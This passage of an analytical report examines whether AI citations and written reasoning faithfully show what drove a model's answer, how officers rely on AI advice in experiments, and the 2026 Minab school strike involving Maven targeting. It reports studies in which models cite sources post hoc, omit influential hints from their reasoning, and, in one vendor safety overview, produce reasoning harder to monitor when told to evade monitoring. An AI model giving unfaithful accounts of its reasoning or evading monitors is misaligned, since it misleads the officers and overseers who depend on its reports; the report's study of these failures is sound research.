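Citations would let the officer open the source cited for each statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then attach a document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but unfaithful, a failure they call post-rationalization.

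To test for this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to answer from documents, answer questions using Wikipedia passages. They copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and ran the model again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

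Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They planted four words from the answer in a passage the model had received but not cited. The citation moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences tested on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on web text. In the control, which left out the planted words, it never moved there. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the words were planted, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

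The two studies differ in model, planted phrase and the answers they counted, so neither gives a general rate for unfaithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing a passage once the words are in it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, rather than as unfaithful citation. They did not check by hand how often this applied. They tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

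Experiments on a model's internal activity support this worry. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts of the model controlled the citation. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and the question. The model could make this decision in parallel with producing the answer. If larger models work the same way, they could cite a document merely because it names Ship A.

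Removing sources tests their influence more directly. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model read ten documents and cited exactly those listed in the answer key. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. One example cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that citations can match the answer key perfectly and still omit most of the documents that influenced the answer.

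Citations look even weaker for audio and video, which military systems use heavily. In *OmniTrace* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-Omni cited a valid source in 82% of its responses about documents, 38% about audio and 31% about video. The paper's tracing method picked out parts of the input while the model generated its answer. For audio, hiding those parts did 3.1 times as much damage as hiding an equal number of parts the model had cited. For video, there was no difference.

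Asking for citations also lowered accuracy on video from 72.3% to 55.3%. *C²-Cite* (2026) similarly found that training a model directly on text with citations could make its answers less correct. A buyer should therefore measure accuracy with and without citations before requiring them.

### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether the chain of thought shows what influenced the answer by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

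Anthropic's 2025 study used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference.

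| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first row matters for a chain with loops because last week's recommendation can return to the model through the database. It then resembles an answer the model gave earlier, which is the kind of influence these models acknowledged least.

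The absolute rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was looser, and the model may have changed. A second automatic classifier gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same answers, instead of 69.7%.

An officer who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

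*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a military chain of components. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, using the same words either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. They counted answers that followed the preference although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so. All 15 models gave such answers more often when the information came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

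A language model in the middle of a chain receives nearly all its input from other software. That input would be evidence about ships instead of a user's opinions, so the gap may be a different size. Simple instructions may not fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute information to its source and state how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because their reasoning covered the user's message less completely.

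*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints, which can be criticized as artificial. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently.

Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that earlier work found models trained to reason more faithful than others, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. Working out a convoy's likely route may require written reasoning. Explaining why one of two ships ranks first probably does not, so a model could reach its answer first and write the reasons afterwards.

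Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several, including asking for the answer before any reasoning, inserting an error into the reasoning and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with the filler, the model did not need the reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a check that suits a headquarters better. The tester changes the factor that the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If the stated reasoning relies on the photograph, for example, the tester replaces it with a photograph of a cargo ship.

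OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports similar concerns at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and finds that none of the three companies publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

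Developers read language models' explanations mainly to catch misbehaviour, and even incomplete explanations can help with that. An explanation that accompanies a recommendation to an officer needs to be more complete, because one missing factor can change what the officer should do.

### What language models can add

The main argument for using language models here is that officers can ask questions that the designers of a fixed screen did not expect. An officer can ask "Which of these reports come from the same photograph?" or "What has changed since midnight?" without knowing how to search a log. The model can also compare records in different formats or languages and flag discrepancies, such as when the port register lists a cargo vessel but tonight's entry lists a naval one.

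When a language model reports a discrepancy between two entries, its answer can be useful even if its account of how it found the discrepancy is wrong, because the officer can open both entries and see that they disagree. The officer cannot check an answer to "Why did you recommend this target?" in the same way, because the process that produced the recommendation is not open to inspection. Language models are therefore better suited to pointing officers to records than to explaining their own choices.

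The experiments on hints and citations did not measure these benefits. Language models have also had weak results at finding the faulty step in a log, so there may be an inconsistency even when the model reports none.

### Designs that limit the risk

One design restricts the language model to wording. An ordinary program takes the outputs and their origins from the provenance record, then reruns the chain to find what would reverse the order. For the ship, it would pass on five facts:

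- Ship A ranks first.
- The aircraft can reach it in 8 minutes, against 20 for Ship B.
- It is 60% likely to be military, on the evidence of one photograph.
- The database entry comes from that photograph.
- Ship B would rank first if Ship A were more than 30 minutes away.

The model turns these facts into prose, and a program checks that all five appear. For routine messages, a fixed template would be safer. The model is worth the extra risk when the officer asks a question that no template covers.

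Another design links each sentence to an intermediate output. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tests a system that enforces a fixed format for citations. If the format or the citation is invalid, the system tries up to three more times. If those attempts also fail, it replies that it cannot answer from the documents, which is more useful to a headquarters than an unsupported sentence. The system produced more frequent and better citations than an ordinary prompt, and helped most with short, verifiable answers.

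The citations still need testing. On one set of questions with five documents each, the models cited only the first two documents 81.8% of the time. A headquarters could shuffle the input documents and check whether the models then cite different ones.

The check of a text against its sources should be separate from the model that wrote the text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses different tests for different kinds of text in reports written by several language models. It compares direct excerpts with the source word for word, and tests whether the source supports each rewritten sentence. Where a note lists its sources only as a group, the method treats all of them as sources for every sentence, which makes it more likely to find support and miss a citation error. Linking each sentence to its own sources allows a stricter check.

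Neither of those tests would catch the word "both" in the ship summary. A program could catch it by tracing the two links back through the provenance record to the same photograph. It could also compare the text with the reruns and reject any summary that omits the factor that decided the order. Both checks require a complete log but no language model.

If the language model itself ranks the ships or selects targets, the log can show which inputs the model received but not how it used them. To find out, testers have to remove each input in turn and run the model several times. With four sources, they need five conditions, including one with all the sources present, so ten runs of each makes 50 runs for one recommendation. A headquarters could do this before a planned strike, but perhaps not when an officer has a minute to decide.

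## Whether explanations help people decide

An officer can receive a faithful summary of a recommendation and still make the wrong decision. The officer may have no time to read it, or may take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the system is right. Only experiments with people can establish whether explanations improve decisions.

### Four outcomes

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the system advises "Ship A first".

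| | The officer accepts | The officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance: the aircraft finds the warship | Under-reliance: the warship goes uninspected |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the aircraft flies to a fishing boat | Appropriate reliance: the aircraft goes to Ship B in time |

The table describes single decisions, whereas a bias is a tendency across many. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on AI more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, undue distrust or "algorithm aversion", is to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it should be followed. If a system is right 95% of the time and the officer knows nothing else, it is sensible to accept all its advice, even though this means over-relying on it in five cases out of 100.

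Automation bias can also make people fail to act when the system raises no alert. Explaining recommendations does not help with these errors of omission, because there is no recommendation to explain.

Relying too much or too little on automated systems has contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in how the Patriot missile system tracked and identified aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

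It can be misleading to judge explanations by whether they make people trust a system more. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| All advice accepted | 68 | 84 |
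| Appropriate decisions | 72 | 72 |

Acceptance has risen by 16, but officers make the same number of appropriate decisions and now accept twice as much wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice can lead to a strike on the wrong building, the explanations have made things worse. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, sets a better aim, which is that a successful explanation lets users assess whether an output is correct and adjust their trust accordingly. In some cases, users should trust the output less after reading the explanation.

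Asking users whether they like the explanations cannot replace counting the four outcomes. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) claim in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness, and they used a program that teaches chess to support this.

### Advice on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a national-security task. Their sample was 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft.

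In most rounds, participants then received advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their answer or switch.

People who knew the least about AI switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge of AI leads people to rely on it too readily.

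The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every switch, including switches to the right answer. Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. For someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart, switching may be as reasonable as keeping their first answer. A further analysis, which separates switches that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one, is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

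The same experiment was run in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where 236 cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

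The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, but it is unclear why. They had a stronger background in AI, though that background did not predict who followed wrong advice. They also volunteered for a small course credit and took part three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training probably helped but say they cannot prove it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it counts as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high. Under the study's design, the cadets would have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice (236 people, five rounds each, four ninths of them with an AI adviser). The advice would have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of these, but the paper counts 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the cadet already agreed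 with the AI. A cadet who had the right answer and kept it would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed confidence. A record of testing is a good reason to give advice more weight in real life, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result therefore shows only that cadets respond to such a label, which a supplier could exploit by calling a system "extensively tested" without saying under what conditions.

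### When explanations made wrong advice more convincing

Neither aircraft study showed participants an explanation. The best-known large experiment that did is reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The paper first identifies a flaw in earlier studies that credited explanations with better decisions. In nearly all of them, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's explanations 74.6%. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even a nonsensical explanation.

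Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

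| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with an explanation of the recommended answer | 88% |

Working with the AI helped people, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

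The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

The study also tested explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. The screen showed reasons for the recommended answer and, when confidence was low, reasons for the alternative as well. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, which is desirable, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants nonetheless liked the version with human-written explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who used it called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

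These experiments used RoBERTa, which is far weaker than current language models, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The result about persuasion may still hold. Even explanations written by people failed to improve accuracy over showing the model's confidence, so poor machine-written explanations cannot be the only reason for the lack of improvement. Today's more fluent explanations could well be more persuasive when they are wrong, though these experiments cannot confirm that.

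### When checking was cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that such results occur because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the advice without checking.

Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The main measure was how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong.

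- **Harder tasks.** Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. On small and medium mazes this made no clear difference. On the largest ones, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance.
- **Harder explanations.** Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but took more work to follow. People who received them over-relied more than those who saw the drawn route, and about as much as people with no explanation.
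- **Obvious errors.** When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. One version coloured the route blue from that point on, and none of the wrong answers was accepted. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher rewards.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In the remaining study, people put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

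In a military chain, the equivalent of the blue line would be a warning that exposes a fault in the evidence. A warning such as "This database entry comes from the same photograph" takes seconds to read, while finding the connection in a log could take many minutes. Written directions worked poorly, which is a reason for caution about having a language model turn everything into paragraphs.

In a maze, however, anyone can see when a route goes through a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer had a visible fault of this kind. An officer cannot tell from a screen who operates Ship A. A wrong recommendation may also come with reasons that look flawless, as with the fishing company's boat whose hull, radar and shipyard record all matched a navy's. The maze studies therefore support explanations that point to something the officer can check, but provide little evidence about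 other kinds.

Another way to make people think is to ask for their own answer before showing the advice. According to Miller, experiments by Buçinca and colleagues found that such "cognitive forcing" slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall performance. People also liked it least, so a headquarters that chose its screens by user preference might reject the one that made users most careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that cognitive forcing also reduced acceptance of correct advice.

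### Learning how a system behaves

In the late 2010s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a large programme on explainable AI (XAI). One of its teams reported its final user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). Participants played a purpose-built game in StarCraft II, a war strategy game, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of it. The explanations improved both the players' understanding of the AI and the joint performance of player and AI. The team found no evidence that either improved significantly without explanations.

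The StarCraft players could use what they learned differently from people judging beer reviews, which may be why the two results look opposite. Someone judging a review has to decide whether to accept one answer, while the players could arrange their own play around the helper's strengths and weaknesses. Before the explanations, some players had what the team called "impressively wrong" ideas about how the helper worked. An explanation that corrects such an idea can help with many later decisions.

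None of these experiments had people work with a chain of components. The aircraft studies used a single adviser, the review and question tasks used a single model, the mazes used a simulated AI, and the game used one helper. An officer working with a chain has to decide which of several outputs to doubt, and none of these experiments measured that.

A direct test would be easy to design. Testers would plant some errors, such as a copied database entry or swapped tracks, in a full chain of components and give officers its recommendations. One group would see only the recommendation and its probability. A second group would also see an explanation of the last component, while a third would instead see the path back to the sources. The testers would count the four outcomes for each group and time every decision.

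### How long a reviewer has

Checking helps only if people have time to do it. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Katrina Manson's account that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The usual figure for staffing is the 20 or so people who handled targeting for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Kahn and colleagues repeat from a 2024 study.

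The two figures come from different statements about different settings. The 20 people worked in one corps before 2026, and they did more than review recommendations. "Process" may also include targets that no person looked at. Still, combining the figures gives a sense of scale. The table assumes that all 20 people do nothing but review, for 12 hours a day without breaks. The last row is a hypothetical burst, since both of Manson's figures are daily.

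| Recommendations | Reviewers at work | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 20 people, 12 hours each | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | 20 people, 12 hours each | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 1,000 in one hour | All 20 at once | 72 seconds |

Suppose a quick look takes one minute and a proper check of the sources takes ten more. At 5,000 recommendations a day, the quick looks take 5,000 of the 14,400 minutes available, leaving 9,400, enough for 940 proper checks, or 19% of recommendations. In the one-hour burst, there is time for 20 proper checks, or 2%. At these rates, explanations are most valuable when they help reviewers choose which recommendations to check. A list of reasons for every target would mostly use up the minute for the quick look.

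Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came to support it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why it had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, so it does not show how common the behaviour is. It also does not show automation bias by itself, because frequent acceptance is appropriate if the advice is nearly always right. To judge whether he relied on the system too much, we would need to know how many of the accepted targets were wrong.

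The targeter's change of mind fits earlier research. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a component may therefore make its users less likely to catch the errors that remain. One remedy is to insert known errors into exercises and record how many the reviewers catch.

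### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Some researchers think the recommendation itself is the problem. Miller compares two friends who both have good judgment. One always says what to do and then gives reasons, even when unsure. The other asks what you have in mind and gives you reasons for and against it. Miller wants decision support to work like the second friend, and calls this hypothesis-driven support.

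Drawing on research by Gary Klein and others, Miller holds that experts use intuition to narrow the choice to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. On this view, a recommendation interrupts the process by fixing attention on one option, and an explanation usually adds support for that option. A tool that gives evidence on whichever option the person raises would fit the way experts think and leave them in control. Because it would make no recommendation, people could not over-rely on one.

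The duty officer would no longer see "Ship A first" on the screen. Instead, the officer would ask about sending the aircraft to Ship A and see a high image score in favour, and a fishing licence and a 40-minute flight against. The officer would then ask the same about Ship B.

There is less evidence for Miller's proposal than for the problem it addresses. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose the one who gives instructions. But people also disliked the forcing methods that made them more careful, so preference is a poor guide to what helps. The experiment on reviews came close to testing the proposal, because one condition highlighted the words supporting each answer. That condition did no better than highlighting the words for one answer or showing confidence alone. However, participants still saw a recommendation, so the result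 leaves Miller's proposal largely untested.

Another objection is that a person who favours Ship A may ask only about Ship A and stop once the answer is encouraging, so the tool would have to show evidence on the alternatives unprompted. The list of evidence can also repeat the faults of the chain, for example by giving a photograph and the database entry copied from it as two points in favour. And where the system is better than the person, withholding its answer may reduce accuracy.

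Most importantly, a person or a tool must first reduce thousands of possible targets to a few. Miller allows the tool to help, but leaving a target off the list is a strong recommendation against it, and harder for the officer to notice than a bad ranking. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. It would suit a planned strike on a building much better than a stream of 5,000 targets a day.

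### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, takes the more radical view that the people who use these systems need practice more than explanations. Wood argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures, while soldiers need to know when the system will work and when it will not. Soldiers already use missiles and other weapons safely without being able to repair them, because training has taught them what to expect.

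Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI systems to working dogs. A handler cannot explain how a dog detects explosives, but learns when to rely on it by working with it over a long time. Wood argues that people should start by treating opaque AI systems similarly and see themselves as handlers, who remain clearly responsible for what happens. Wood admits that the comparison is imperfect and offers it as a starting point.

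Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance (whether it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical), following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. A system may reliably find enemy vehicles but never take account of civilians nearby, so a handler would need to learn both what it does well and what it ignores.

Wood also warns that an explainable system can give its users a false sense that little can go wrong. The results on reviews support this concern, since explanations made wrong advice more acceptable. In the StarCraft study, players improved with explanations and showed no significant improvement without them, which is evidence against the stronger claim that practice can replace explanations. The West Point result is encouraging about military education in general, but those cadets had never trained with the aid they used.

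The comparison fits a military chain badly. A handler works with the same dog for years, but the Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven within months, and knowledge of the old model's habits may mislead people about the new one. A handler also soon finds out whether the dog was right, while someone who approves targets may never learn what was in the building. Without that feedback, experience can turn into unfounded confidence.

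Third, experience teaches an officer how the system usually behaves, for example, that it gives poor image scores in fog. Clerk 2's copying of tonight's database entry from a photograph is unrelated to that usual behavior, so the officer needs a record of this one recommendation to discover it. Wood also writes mainly about weapons that can select and attack targets. Their users need above all to predict what the weapons will do, whereas people who receive advice can still stop and look at the evidence.

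Explanations and practice work best together in an exercise, where the instructors know the right answers and nobody has to decide within a minute. Trainees could first accept or reject a set of recommendations, some with planted errors, and then trace each error back to the component where it began. They would learn which warnings justify a ten-minute check. Whenever a supplier changed a component, instructors would have to repeat the exercise with new errors suited to the changed component.

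## The Minab school strike as a test of tracing

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and US targeting data still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to a Bloomberg investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, the site went through the Maven Smart System and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. The strike is therefore a real case for examining whether attribution, provenance or a warning could have exposed an error in time.

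The Pentagon has not published its own account. CNN reported in July that a general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike, led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). In May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). A letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) asked for the complete report and a public version by 20 July. In mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). News coverage up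 to early December contains no sign of a release.

A House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days to hand over the report once it is complete. The 30 days cannot start while the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing, as it did in October. Almost everything known about what happened inside the military therefore comes from anonymous sources, and the report could contradict them.

Counts of the dead also differ. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to AP. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 students (Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*), and Amnesty International gives the same figures (Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). Cohen, citing Iranian state media, reports that 168 children and 14 adults died, or 182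 people. But AP reports that state media put the total at 168, and the UN and Iranian officials cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* also give 168 as the total. The figure of 182 therefore looks too high, probably because a total of 168 dead was mistaken for 168 dead children.

### From military compound to first-day target

Much of the detail about the databases comes from an earlier Bloomberg story, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report of 7 July on the warnings. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) adds that the military kept revalidating the site. The following sequence draws on these and the sources above.

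| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building and the base in one compound | Straight Arrow News |
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall or fence appears between them, and the school gets its own entrance | Livingstone, Straight Arrow News |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings | Los Angeles Times |
| 2019 | An analyst notes changes to the site in a tool with no link to the main targeting database | Los Angeles Times, The Decoder |
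| After 2019 | Reviewers look at the site several times, but nobody corrects the database | The Decoder, Senator Kaine's office |
| Before the strike | Commanders set aside alerts that target data need checking again | Aydogan |
| Before the strike | The old classification goes into Maven, and the site emerges among the recommended first-day targets | Los Angeles Times |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds | Los Angeles Times |

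The order of the two steps before the strike is not public. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school, while Tehran Times reports at least three missiles.

The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it and is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes preliminary findings that Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA data.

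Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote in 2019. Bloomberg reported that the note was about modifications to the site, while a US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The exact wording matters because a new wall would have been a reason to look at the site again, whereas a school would have been a reason to remove it from the list.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, old imagery can't be the whole explanation, because an image from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall went up and the play markings appeared. Unless it was too blurred to show them, the image contained evidence that the site's classification was wrong. CNN's sources say that much of the data behind the opening targets, including data on the base next door, was more than ten years old. The two figures could both be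 right if somebody added newer images to an older record without changing the site's classification.

### Competing accounts of the failure

CNN's sources put much of the blame on senior commanders. The platform for developing targets had built-in alerts for information that needed rechecking, and three people told CNN that commanders bypassed them. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike. "It was obviously old info," one source said in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

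Analysts did not manage to update every record in time. They had reportedly started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones until later. That order makes sense for avoiding strikes on the wrong location, because a launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct.

The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg blamed many smaller failures that added up, rather than a single catastrophic decision. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Work on target lists that once took hours took several minutes in Maven. Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

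Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. Palantir's statement may well be correct, since software that accurately passes on a false record has not malfunctioned. But it does not explain why users expected a check that the company says was not its job, and outsiders cannot test the claim that no evidence points to the software while the investigation stays secret.

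An earlier account places almost no blame on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that in March former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who analyse images and build target lists. Analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A week before the Semafor article, The Washington Post (2026) had also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

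Much of Albergotti's account describes the usual procedure, not what is known to have happened at Minab. Reviewers normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new images, pixel by pixel, but nobody has established whether they did so here. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that check on the first day of a campaign.

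The explanations "people, not AI" and "too much reliance on AI" mostly cover different parts of the failure. Albergotti's sources explain how the error got into the data, while Bloomberg's officials explain why nobody caught it later. People who wrongly expect software to catch their mistakes are still making a human error. None of these accounts shows that a language model selected the Minab site or summarised its record.

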